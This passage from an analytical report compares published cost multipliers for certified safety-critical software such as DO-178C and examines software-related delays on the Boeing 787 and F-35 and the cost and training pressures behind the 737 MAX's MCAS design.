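Hilderman's increases, like those in the objective counts, are largest at level C and small after that, though his increase at level C is far smaller than the rise in the number of objectives. (His text gives no number for level B, and the 10 per cent here is the one Solcept attributes to him.) The rates in lines a day show a different pattern, with effort per line rising at every level and perhaps most at level A, where DO-178C adds only two objectives. The two sets of Rockwell Collins figures also disagree on the increase from level D to level B, with the lines a day implying a factor of about 3.2 and the percentages a factor of 2.2.

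The number of objectives that need an independent checker seems to fit the lines-per-day figures better. It rises from 5 at level D to 33 at level A, a factor of 6.6, near the middle of the 5.3 to 8.3 range. The match may be a coincidence, because the other widely copied version of these counts rises from 2 to 30, a factor of 15, and four levels are too few to choose between the explanations.

MC/DC alone is unlikely to double the effort at level A, since by the earlier rough count it adds only about a fifth to the minimum number of tests. More independent checking and more difficult software probably explain much of the rest of the increase.

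### Time records and a cost model

A better-documented multiplier comes from computer security. The Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK) began as a research project to build an operating system that met or exceeded class A1, the highest class in the US Defense Department's security criteria. Over seven years it became a product called the Standard Mail Guard. Because they worked under a government contract, the developers had to keep detailed time records, which show how much time they spent on each kind of task from 1987 to 1992.

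Class A1 required formal assurance, which meant writing mathematical specifications, proving properties of them and showing that the code corresponded to them. These tasks added about 58 per cent to the development cost of the security-critical software and uncovered 68 per cent of the security flaws that the developers found in LOCK's critical security mechanisms.

Formal assurance helped much less with the later product. Only 14 per cent of the flaws the Mail Guard developers detected were of a kind that formal assurance could reveal, and the formal assurance team found 19 per cent of the total. The proofs covered the properties the team had modelled, and most of the product's faults were outside those properties.

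The 58 per cent covers only formal methods, added to a project that already did a great deal of testing and documentation. It does not measure the total cost of assurance, which would be higher, or the cost of DO-178C level A, which does not require proofs. Its advantage over the consultants' figures is that it comes from hours recorded during the work.

Academic estimates mostly come from models. In *The Cost of Quality*, Ganssle (2012) summarises a paper by Oddur Benediktsson that used COCOMO to estimate effort at the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508. The paper estimated that SIL 3 software takes about 1.7 times the effort of a nominal product, but that organisations at CMM level 4 need no more effort for SIL 3 software than ordinary organisations need for software with no safety role.

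The comparison varies both the integrity level and the organisation. An organisation at CMM level 4 would also build its ordinary software more cheaply, and COCOMO uses the same reliability multiplier whatever the organisation's maturity. The multiplier for SIL 3 at such an organisation would therefore still be about 1.7.

A related paper shows how the model treats maturity. Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick (2001), in *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems*, isolate the reliability multiplier (RELY) and the scale factor for process maturity (PMAT) in COCOMO II's effort formula:

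PM = a × RELY × Size^(b + 0.01 × PMAT)

The process maturity rating (PMAT) falls from 7.80 for the least mature organisations to zero at CMM level 5. The constants a and b incorporate all the other ratings.

For a program of 100,000 lines, moving from the upper half of CMM level 1 to level 4 lowers PMAT from 6.24 to 1.56 and cuts effort by 19 per cent. This reduces a multiplier of 1.7 to about 1.4. Through PMAT alone, the same move would cancel the whole increase only in a program of about 84 million lines. Ganssle's reported result is therefore possible only if maturity also improves other ratings or has a stronger effect than in this calculation.

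Benediktsson's 1.7 also matches the factor derived from Harpia's ratings, but this does not confirm either number, because both come from COCOMO's multipliers rather than from a count of hours spent on assurance.

### The published figures together

The table lists each multiplier with its baseline, how its author arrived at it and what interest the author had.

| Source | Baseline | Multiplier | Method | Interest |
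|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilderman, about 2014 | CMMI 2–3 | 1.25–1.4 overall; 1.15 at level D, 1.55 at level C | Consulting experience | Sells DO-178C services |
| Rockwell Collins, 2009, in Solcept | CMMI 2–3 | 2.0–2.9 at level D; 4.4–6.4 at level B | Increase on Hilderman's range; unnamed industry averages | Makes certified avionics |
| Rockwell Collins, 2009, in Koopman | Level D | 5.3–8.3 at level A | Lines a day from industry experience | Makes certified avionics |
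| ISO 26262 article, 2018 or later, in Solcept | A system that works | 1.5–3 at ASIL A; 2–4 at B; 5–8 at C; 10 or more at D | Suggested planning values | Unclear |
| Solcept, undated | Improvised development | 5 at levels D and C; 7 at levels B and A | Judgement from other published figures | Sells safety-critical development |
| LOCK records, 1987–1992 | Same project without formal assurance | 1.58 | Recorded hours | Developer under US government contract |
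| Benediktsson, about 2000, in Ganssle | Nominal COCOMO project | 1.7 at SIL 3 | Model | Academic |

Only the LOCK figure is based on published time records, and it comes from formal methods work in a security project. The most commonly quoted aviation and car figures are expert opinion or adjustments of other people's estimates.

### Why the answers differ so much

The choice of baseline probably explains more of the spread than any other factor. Solcept also cites another article by Hilderman, which starts from basic development with little beyond code. Adding requirements, design, testing and the habits of a safety-minded team raises the cost to 3.15 times that baseline before anyone applies for certification. Level D then adds 40 per cent, and level B adds 30 per cent on top of that. A level B project therefore costs 5.7 times as much as basic development, 1.8 times as much as safety-minded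 development without certification, and 1.3 times as much as a level D project.

Hilderman's two articles are hard to reconcile. One puts the cost of level D at 15 per cent above that of a team at CMMI level 2 to 3. The other puts it at 40 per cent above that of a team that already works to safety standards without certification, though this team is better prepared and should face the smaller increase.

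Koopman similarly reports that, in his experience, well-run teams produce mission-critical embedded software at up to 16 lines of code a day when no lives depend on it. That is about the pace of level B in the Rockwell Collins figures, and slower than the whole range for level D. Comparing his rate with the level D rates would make level D software appear cheaper than good uncertified software. The two sources probably don't count the same work or the same lines, so dividing a rate from one by a rate from the other doesn't give a reliable multiplier.

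NASA surveyed the US aviation software industry in the winter of 1998 to 1999, partly because companies had complained about the cost and delay of software approval. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports that about 54 per cent of the 292 respondents knew their company's CMM rating. Of those, more than 90 per cent put it at level 2 or higher, including 56 per cent at level 2 and 18 per cent at level 3. A baseline of CMMI 2 to 3 was therefore realistic for many US avionics companies, although almost half the respondents could not give a rating and the companies chose who took part.

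Other industries looked less prepared. Benediktsson and colleagues used trial assessments for an international standard that grades individual processes, such as design or testing, from 0 to 5. They proposed a minimum grade for each SIL, including grade 3 for SIL 3 and grade 4 for SIL 4, and compared the assessment results with those minimums. In the projects with the most severe possible consequences, about 42 per cent of processes fell at least two grades short. A company in that position would face a much higher multiplier than a well-organised avionics supplier, because it would have to pay for basic process discipline as well as certification.

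*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by Graydon and Holloway, reports on a 2014 workshop about how to test whether safety standards work. Several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If so, the standard costs those teams only what they spend on proving their work to outsiders. But these were opinions, and a company that has to pass an audit cannot easily show what it would have done without one.

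Participants in the workshops that preceded NASA's survey raised more than 200 concerns, which the researchers grouped into 14 issues. One was that nobody knew how far DO-178B provided benefits beyond other accepted industry practice. The researchers investigated six of the issues but not this one, so the survey did not settle it.

The survey instead collected opinions on the approval process. About 30 per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with it, and for every stage of the software life cycle at least 85 per cent rated the FAA's written policy as barely sufficient or insufficient. Hayhurst and colleagues concluded that weak guidance appeared to cause major delays and unnecessary spending. A multiplier from that period would therefore include the cost of unclear guidance as well as the cost of rigour.

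The scope of the figures also varies. Hilderman counts only software and leaves out the duplicated hardware that level A requires, which he says greatly increases the cost of the product. Solcept's factors cover electronics as well as software, and apply only to the part of a product that performs a safety function. If only a tenth of a product's software is safety-related, applying a factor of 7 to all of it gives seven times the ordinary cost. Keeping that tenth separate and applying the factor only to it gives about 1.6 times. Solcept warns that its factors are too low for products with only a simple safety function, because handling hardware faults and writing documents takes a lot of work compared with the function itself.

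Cost also depends on experience. Hilderman writes that DO-178C is never cheap, "certainly not on the first project", and his low estimates assume a company that can reuse much of its existing process. *Safe Software* (Wong, Demel and colleagues, 2011) reviewed five safety standards and several projects, some with large cost overruns and some with reasonable costs. It argued that projects with mature processes and suitable tools can meet strict safety requirements at a reasonable cost. The economical projects show that low costs are possible, but not how often other companies achieve them.

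Solcept estimates that making existing software safe takes almost as much effort as developing it, because the team usually has to restructure it to meet the safety requirements. A new entrant therefore saves less by reusing old code than it might expect.

Finally, cost per line of code is a poor measure. Koopman counts non-comment lines that the team wrote or substantially rewrote, while Harpia may have counted lines that a code generator produced. A reader of Koopman's article objected that careful design produces fewer lines. If a team spends 12,000 hours on a program and simplifies it from 12,000 lines to 8,000 with no extra effort, the hours per line rise from 1 to 1.5, though the program is better. Koopman replied that such differences matter less across tens of thousands of typical lines.

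### Which range fits which baseline

The estimates disagree less when they are grouped by baseline. These are the lowest and highest values for aviation software from Hilderman, Rockwell Collins and Solcept, including Solcept's conversions to a baseline of improvised development.

| Baseline | Level D | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised development | 3.6–7.3 | 5.1–16 |
| CMMI level 2 to 3 | 1.15–2.9 | 1.7–6.4 |
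| Safety-minded development without certification | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| A certified level D project | 1 | 1.3–3.2 |

The low ends for a CMMI baseline are probably too low. Hilderman gives 1.4 and 1.8 for teams that already follow safety practices, and a team with fewer of those practices should not need a smaller increase. Ranges of about 1.4 to 2.9 for level D and 1.8 to 6.4 for level B are easier to defend. The high ends depend on Rockwell Collins's unsourced averages, so a planner at an experienced company has good reason to start near the bottom of each range.

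A tenfold cost increase is plausible only for software at the strictest levels, and only compared with a team that previously wrote few requirements or tests. Even in that case, nobody in this group published project records to support it.

The multiplier for level A is even more uncertain. Hilderman's steps between levels put it slightly above 1.7 times the CMMI baseline. Scaling Rockwell Collins's own level B multiplier by its change in lines of code per day from B to A gives 7 to 17 times. The upper figures include the extra difficulty of flight control software compared with radio software, and no published comparison of similar programs at different levels separates that difficulty from the cost of assurance.

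## Software delays in the Boeing 787 and F-35 programmes

Cost multipliers measure hours of work, but certified software can also delay a whole programme. Whether it does depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest and so sets the earliest possible finish date. A delay to any task on this path delays the programme, but other tasks can slip a little without affecting the finish date.

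Suppose a new aircraft needs 15 months of software work and 14 months of assembly, done in parallel, before it can fly. The software is on the critical path, and assembly has one month of slack. If both run three months late, the aircraft flies three months late. Finishing the software on time would have saved only one month, because assembly would still have ended in month 17. Overlapping delays like these make it hard to determine how much of a real delay is due to software.

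### How certified software gets onto the critical path

Requirements for flight software depend on decisions about the aircraft, such as which sensors it carries and how its control surfaces move. If the designers settle those decisions late, the software team has to wait or start from a guess and correct it later. Integration, the last stage, needs the real flight computers and the equipment they control, so late hardware also delays the software. Engineers find many faults only at this stage, such as two suppliers interpreting the same signal differently, when little time is left for repairs.

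Certification slows each repair. In the ground-spoiler example, changing how long a wheel must spin before the reading counts affects four of the 14 controlled items: one low-level requirement, the source file and two test cases. Independent reviewers must check the changes, and the team must confirm the traceability links and rerun the tests. Many of these steps must happen in order, which limits how much time extra staff can save. A commercial team whose software needs no certification could make the same change and release it that afternoon.

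### Flight-control software on the 787

Boeing planned to fly its 787 airliner for the first time in the summer of 2007, but in early September it postponed the flight by three to four months. FlightGlobal reported that Mike Bair, who ran the programme, attributed the delay mainly to late flight-control software from Honeywell and a shortage of fasteners.

Honeywell's chief financial officer, Dave Anderson, told an investors' conference that the software should be ready soon, now that the flight control system had been fully defined. He added that integration needs stable requirements. His remarks suggested that the software was late because Boeing had finished its own design late. Rockwell Collins's chief executive, Clay Jones, said at the same conference that his company's pilot controls were late for the same reason, although they arrived in time for the original first flight date.

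Both men were speaking to investors and had reason to blame their customer, but they supplied different products and gave the same explanation, which makes it more believable. Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, praised Honeywell for adding hundreds of people to the work. This evidence shows that the delay required extra labour from Honeywell, as COCOMO II would predict for a compressed schedule. It does not show how many weeks came from the late design and how many from Honeywell's own performance.

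The delay soon grew. By early November 2007 Boeing had postponed the first aircraft by six months and moved an estimated 30 to 35 deliveries from 2008 to 2009, according to eWeek's *Boeing Scrubs New Jets Takeoff* (2007). The company blamed flight-control software, systems integration, parts shortages and out-of-sequence manufacturing. It also replaced Bair with Pat Shanahan, who came from its missile defence business.

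### Brakes that worked but lacked evidence

In July 2008 Shanahan identified the software that controls and monitors the 787's brakes as a new problem. "It's not that the brakes don't work, it's the traceability of the software," he told reporters at the Farnborough Airshow, as Reuters reported. Hydro-Aire, part of the US engineering company Crane, was developing the system under a subcontract from General Electric's Smiths aerospace unit. Crane had to rewrite parts of the software so that it could be verified for certification. The French company that made the wheels and brakes had already delivered its equipment for the first flight.

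Missing traceability can force a rewrite because code that serves no requirement must be removed or given one. Shanahan did not say whether this was Crane's problem.

The brake case comes closer than most to isolating the cost of assurance, because Boeing said the software already worked. The records still had a purpose, since a brake controller with an untested function could release the brakes on a wet runway. Boeing also based its claim that the brakes worked only on its own and its suppliers' tests.

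When Shanahan announced the rewrite, he kept to the official schedule and still expected the first flight in the fourth quarter of 2008. He described the brakes as one of several areas where time was tight.

Crane and GE later disagreed about who should pay for further work. Crane expected to finish a system that met the original requirements, but said that Boeing had since changed them. It argued that it did not have to do the additional development without customer funding, and warned investors that the cost could be material. Boeing and GE said that the initial system was complete and "can fly today". FlightGlobal reported during the negotiations that GE said the changes were for later production aircraft.

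Both accounts could be true, since a system may be good enough for the first aircraft and still need more work for later ones. The dispute also helps explain why reliable cost figures are scarce. Contracts determine whether the aircraft maker, the main supplier or the subcontractor records the cost of extra verification, and each has a reason to attribute the work to someone else's change.

### Software compared with fasteners and suppliers

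The fastener shortage disrupted production more than a missing part normally would. Suppliers sent unfinished sections to Boeing's final assembly line, where workers had to complete them. Thousands of temporary fasteners held the first aircraft together, and Boeing had to trace and replace them one by one because of poor documentation, which also slowed work on the brake software.

By July 2008 the 787 had gone through three major delays. Reuters attributed them to parts shortages and incomplete work from suppliers, and did not mention software. While discussing the brakes, Shanahan conceded that the middle section of the first aircraft needed more work and that wing parts were still in short supply. The fuselage of the fourth aircraft was two to three weeks late.

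The 787 first flew in December 2009, more than two years after the original date. Boeing's statements support treating flight-control software as one of two main causes of the first three or four months of delay and as a contributor to the longer delay that followed, but not as the cause of most of the two years. If the fastener problem alone would have kept the aircraft from flying in the autumn of 2007, delivering the software on time would have saved little time.

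### The F-35's new computers

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Military authorities, rather than the FAA or EASA, approve it for flight, and much of its delayed code is mission software, which runs the sensors, cockpit displays and weapons. Its software delays are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to build large, dependable software than of what civil certification costs.

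Two linked upgrades caused most of the F-35's software delay. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the aircraft a new main processor, more memory and new cockpit displays. Block 4 is a larger package of new weapons, radar improvements and other functions, many of which need TR-3 to work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tracked both upgrades. The figures below come from its report *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), except the original TR-3 price, which comes from The Edge Singapore.

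| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average lateness of delivered aircraft | 61 days (2023) | 238 days (2024) |
| Cost of Block 4 | $10.6 billion | $16.5 billion (2021 estimate) |
| Completion of Block 4 | 2026 | 2031 at the earliest, with fewer functions |
| Cost of TR-3 | $712 million (2018) | $1.9 billion |
| First combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 | 2023 | 2026 |

All 110 F-35s that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late. The cost of Block 4 rose by 56 per cent, which GAO attributes only partly to delays. It also cites added functions, testing and laboratory upgrades, and a weak business case. In September 2025 the 2021 estimate was still the most recent, and GAO was waiting for the Pentagon to cost the smaller version of the upgrade. TR-3 costs about 2.6 times its original price, and the Pentagon is paying the extra $1.14 billion.

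From July 2023 to July 2024 the US services would not accept new F-35s because TR-3 was not ready. Lockheed Martin kept building the aircraft and stored as many as 110 of them, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). The services then agreed to take aircraft with software that left some combat functions disabled, although they already worked on older F-35s. They use these aircraft for training.

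The Pentagon withheld about $5 million for each of these F-35s until Lockheed Martin met certain conditions. By May 2025 it had accepted 174, so the withheld payments would have totalled roughly $870 million before any releases. It was less strict about bonuses for on-time delivery. When it became clear that Lockheed Martin would miss them, the programme office redirected more than $100 million of that money to pay the company for better software laboratories.

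### What held the F-35 up

F-35 programme officials named TR-3 as the main reason for late deliveries in 2024, but software caused only some of TR-3's problems. The design of its new processor was immature, and the supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. New sensors that warn the pilot of missiles were still being tested in 2025. The software was also unstable in the air and on the ground, with faults that affected the radar and cockpit displays. Test pilots found that it did not start reliably, which GAO traced to both software and hardware flaws.

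Ordinary parts were also in short supply. In February 2025, 52 aircraft were waiting for parts, and the final stage of the production line had more than 4,000 shortages, twice the historic average. About 1,600 of these involved TR-3 hardware, and the flap on the front of the wing was another persistent problem. In 2024, Pratt & Whitney delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days, but this had not delayed aircraft production because the engines were not on the critical path.

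The Pentagon's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), published its annual report for fiscal 2025 in March 2026. The chapter *F-35 Lightning II* compares three successive versions of the software for the aircraft's older computers, known as TR-2.

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned iterations | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | at least 13 |
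| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | not released by September 2025 |
| Months from first test flight to release | 13 | 13 | more than 45 |
| All planned functions delivered | Yes | No | No |

A release date can be a poor measure of progress, as the middle column shows. Version 30R07 came out on time, but it needed more than twice the planned iterations and lacked some planned functions. New hardware only partly explains the slow progress of 30R08, which runs on computers that most of the fleet already uses. TR-3 did contribute to the delay, because the programme had converted most of its development test aircraft to the new computers.

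In February 2024 the test team stopped operational testing of F-35 software version 30R08 because of critical deficiencies and poor stability, and it resumed limited testing eight months later. During fiscal 2025 it wrote 17 deficiency reports on the version, six of them in the most severe category. Many were about functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing (repeating old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken). These failures are a strong sign that changes were reaching the test pilots without enough checking, even though a testing office can be expected to call for more testing.

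Skimping on assurance may therefore have delayed the F-35. Each fault found by a pilot instead of a regression test required another iteration and more flights with a limited number of test aircraft. The 787's brake software worked but lacked the evidence needed for certification. Either problem can delay a programme by months, so comparing delays without distinguishing between the two would reveal little about the burden of certification.

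Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied the phrase "predominately unusable" to TR-3, but DOT&E's published chapter uses the equivalent phrase for 30R08, the TR-2 version. The chapter describes the latest TR-3 software as unsuitable for dedicated operational testing. The difference matters little in practice, because no TR-3 version had undergone that testing by September 2025, even though TR-3 at first only had to reproduce what the older computers already did.

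### Where the F-35 stood in 2026

By the end of September 2025 the US services had received 812 F-35s. None of the 158 with TR-3 was combat-capable. GAO had reported that Lockheed Martin expected to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026. In March 2026 The Aviationist had no confirmation that any had been delivered.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time in which F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 25 per cent in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reported that Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 fall to new aircraft held back by software, and also blamed scarce parts and corrosion. Software cannot explain most of the decline, which began in 2021, before any TR-3 aircraft arrived.

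New hardware may delay combat readiness further. A senior member of the House Armed Services Committee said in March 2026 that aircraft would start leaving the factory that autumn with ballast in the nose instead of the new radar. The older radar needs a different bulkhead, so Lockheed Martin cannot simply install that.

American Machinist's *Pentagon Projects 10% Rise in F-35 Program Cost* reports that the estimated cost of buying the US fleet rose from $485 billion to $536 billion, and lists software and technology updates among several causes.

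The Pentagon has continued to buy F-35s despite these problems. In October 2026 it agreed a ten-year framework with Lockheed Martin for at least 850 aircraft, subject to approval and funding by Congress. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* that production would continue at 156 aircraft a year. A year earlier, GAO had noted that 156 was the factory's maximum and that the company could not meet a demand of 153.

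### Growing code and the "affordability wall"

The F-35's difficulties seem to fit an older warning that safety-critical software was becoming too expensive to build. The warning is usually credited to Redman and colleagues (2010), whose *Virtual Integration for Improved System Design* came out of the aerospace industry's System Architecture Virtual Integration (SAVI) project. Tool vendors now repeat it too. *Making Safety-Critical Software Development Affordable with Static Analysis*, from CodeSecure, which sells tools that search code for defects, states that such software "has hit the 'affordability' wall" and includes a graph of the estimated amount of code on board aircraft rising towards a limit between 1960 and 2020.

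The argument is based on compound growth. If the code in a new aircraft doubles every four years and each developer's output stays the same, the work grows 32-fold in 20 years. If output per developer rises by 5 per cent a year, the work still grows about twelvefold. No budget can keep up with that forever, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions are true.

The weakest assumption is CodeSecure's output rate of five lines of code a day, for which it cites a 2000 paper by Benediktsson. That rate matches Harpia's flight-control project, but level D software reaches 25 to 64 lines a day in Rockwell Collins's figures. At five lines a day, a 10-million-line program would take about 9,100 person-years. If only a tenth of it needed level A and the rest could be written at 40 lines a day, it would take about 1,900. Where the wall lies therefore depends heavily on how much code needs the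 strictest treatment and whether designers can keep that code separate.

Code size is also hard to measure. The Aviationist repeats a long-standing figure of more than 8 million lines for the F-35, while a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti gives more than 20 million. The counts probably differ in scope; one may include ground systems, for example, and the other only software on the aircraft. If code size doubles every four years, a 2.5-fold gap equals more than five years of growth, so a curve drawn through such counts cannot place a limit precisely.

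CodeSecure states, without a source, that software makes up a third of the cost of a new aircraft. This does not fit the F-35 well, because all development, including hardware, accounts for $87 billion of the $485 billion acquisition estimate, or 18 per cent. Software might still account for a third of an airliner's development budget, which is much smaller than the cost of building the whole fleet.

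The F-35 partly supports the warning. Its software was late and expensive, so the programme removed some functions from Block 4 and moved others to later upgrades that it has not defined. That looks more like a gradual loss of capability than a hard limit. A government that plans to spend more than $2 trillion on buying and operating one type of aircraft can tolerate overruns that would ruin a smaller manufacturer.

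Tools like CodeSecure's would not remove the problem either, judging by the company's own figures. CodeSecure estimates savings of $126 per defect and 15 defects per thousand lines, or about $1.90 a line. That is 2 to 8 per cent of the $25 to $100 a line that Coverity gives for DO-178 certification.

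## Cost and schedule pressure in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing kept the 737 MAX much closer to schedule than the 787, but two of the new aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second, until the pilots could no longer recover.

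Much of the evidence about Boeing's decisions comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published after an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, its main findings are based on Boeing's emails, meeting notes and test records, and it includes parts of Boeing's reply.

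### The decision to update an old aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. A month later James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737 and that it would probably build a new small aircraft instead. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft.

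Boeing changed its mind within months and launched the MAX in August 2011. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated at the time that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion to develop and a new aircraft about $10 billion. Updating the 737 also let Boeing apply for an amended certificate, under which parts of the design could keep meeting older rules. The MAX team had a countdown clock in a conference room. Its general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, described the clock as an "excitement generator".

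### The price of simulator training

The FAA uses a scale from A to E, with E the strictest, to grade the training pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft. Pilots can meet level A by reading a bulletin. Level B adds lectures or a computer course with a test, while level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than level B training for the MAX, because simulator sessions take pilots off the flight schedule and some airlines had no suitable simulator.

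In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the promise put between $200 million and $391 million at stake. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken about 7 to 8 per cent of that.

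The goal of limiting pilot training to level B affected the MAX's design. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee's staff that level B training "was a design objective". In May 2013 he listed a change connected with MCAS among the risks to achieving that objective. Earlier that year an engineer had proposed adding a computed airspeed reading, which the 787 already had, to check against the measured one. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

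Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the matter. The FAA provisionally approved level B training in August 2016 and estimated that the computer course would take about two hours. When colleagues raised the possibility of simulator training in March 2017, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, replied, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He later persuaded at least one airline not to use simulators for its MAX pilots.

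### Presenting MCAS as part of an older system

Boeing's engineers had a similar reason to make MCAS look familiar. According to a May 2013 entry in the company's tracking database, "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changes to manuals and training. Notes circulated that June included a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The team decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

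In September 2020 Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS. It said that its employees had repeatedly described the system to regulators and customers by name and as "new", and that the team had decided to keep the name. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA such information and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, but noted that the team had also agreed to present MCAS externally as an addition to that system. No senior executive attended the meeting, so the notes are better evidence of what engineers believed a new function would cost than of a plan by Boeing's leadership.

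How much this description affected the FAA's review is harder to establish. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. The team believed that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have asked for an issue paper, a document for settling an unusual certification question. They thought this paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The FAA and Boeing worked through 88 issue papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

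The pilots knew even less about MCAS. In March 2016 Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove it from the flight crew's manual, and an FAA official agreed. The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash later wrote that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its action for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

### A hazard rating that depended on seconds

The hazard class of an MCAS failure depended on how quickly pilots would react. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's documents gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time, the same figure as in FAA guidance.

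The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing, for certification, had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. The major rating permitted a design that depended on one sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled it out, because FAA rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing also did not designate MCAS as safety-critical, a step that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny.

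Boeing recorded the slow simulator test in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about the test, though no rule required it to. The original rating may have been an honest mistake, because the four-second assumption was standard in the industry, but Boeing had a test result that contradicted the assumption.

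In May 2014 Boeing staff discussed whether to warn pilots when MCAS failed to activate. According to the notes, that failure would be rated minor with a warning and major without one. Boeing dropped its plan for a separate MCAS light and used the existing speed trim warning.

### More power with one sensor

Boeing originally designed MCAS for a tight, high-speed turn that pilots fly in certification tests. On 30 March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed, because the MAX had to meet FAA requirements on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

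Boeing should have revisited its safety assessment after the redesign, since a more powerful MCAS could do more harm when it failed. In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures. Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual about three hours after the redesign was approved. The FAA official who granted his request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

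Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA asked whether one failed sensor could trigger the system. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, as happened in both crashes. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the slow simulator test existed.

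The evidence that cost led Boeing to rely on one sensor is weaker than the evidence on training. The committee attributes that choice mainly to faulty assumptions, including that pilots would correct any malfunction.

### The alert that Boeing planned to repair in 2020

The MAX's approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. A software error linked the alert to an optional cockpit display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing blamed its supplier, although Boeing had itself tested and approved the software in July 2015 without noticing the problem.

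Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, and decided to postpone the repair until 2020, when it planned to introduce the larger MAX 10. An employee acting for the FAA agreed to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working.

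Combining repairs with a planned release makes economic sense when every change needs recertification. Boeing did not consider the alert necessary for safety, and the FAA agreed that its regulations did not require one. But the FAA held that Boeing had to deliver a working alert once it was part of the approved design. It is uncertain whether the alert would have saved either flight, but it might have helped the Lion Air crew or mechanics identify the faulty sensor, which had already caused trouble on the previous flight.

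### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a manufacturer choose employees to check compliance on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept control of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016 and of the second in January 2017, when it sent the second back for corrections. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

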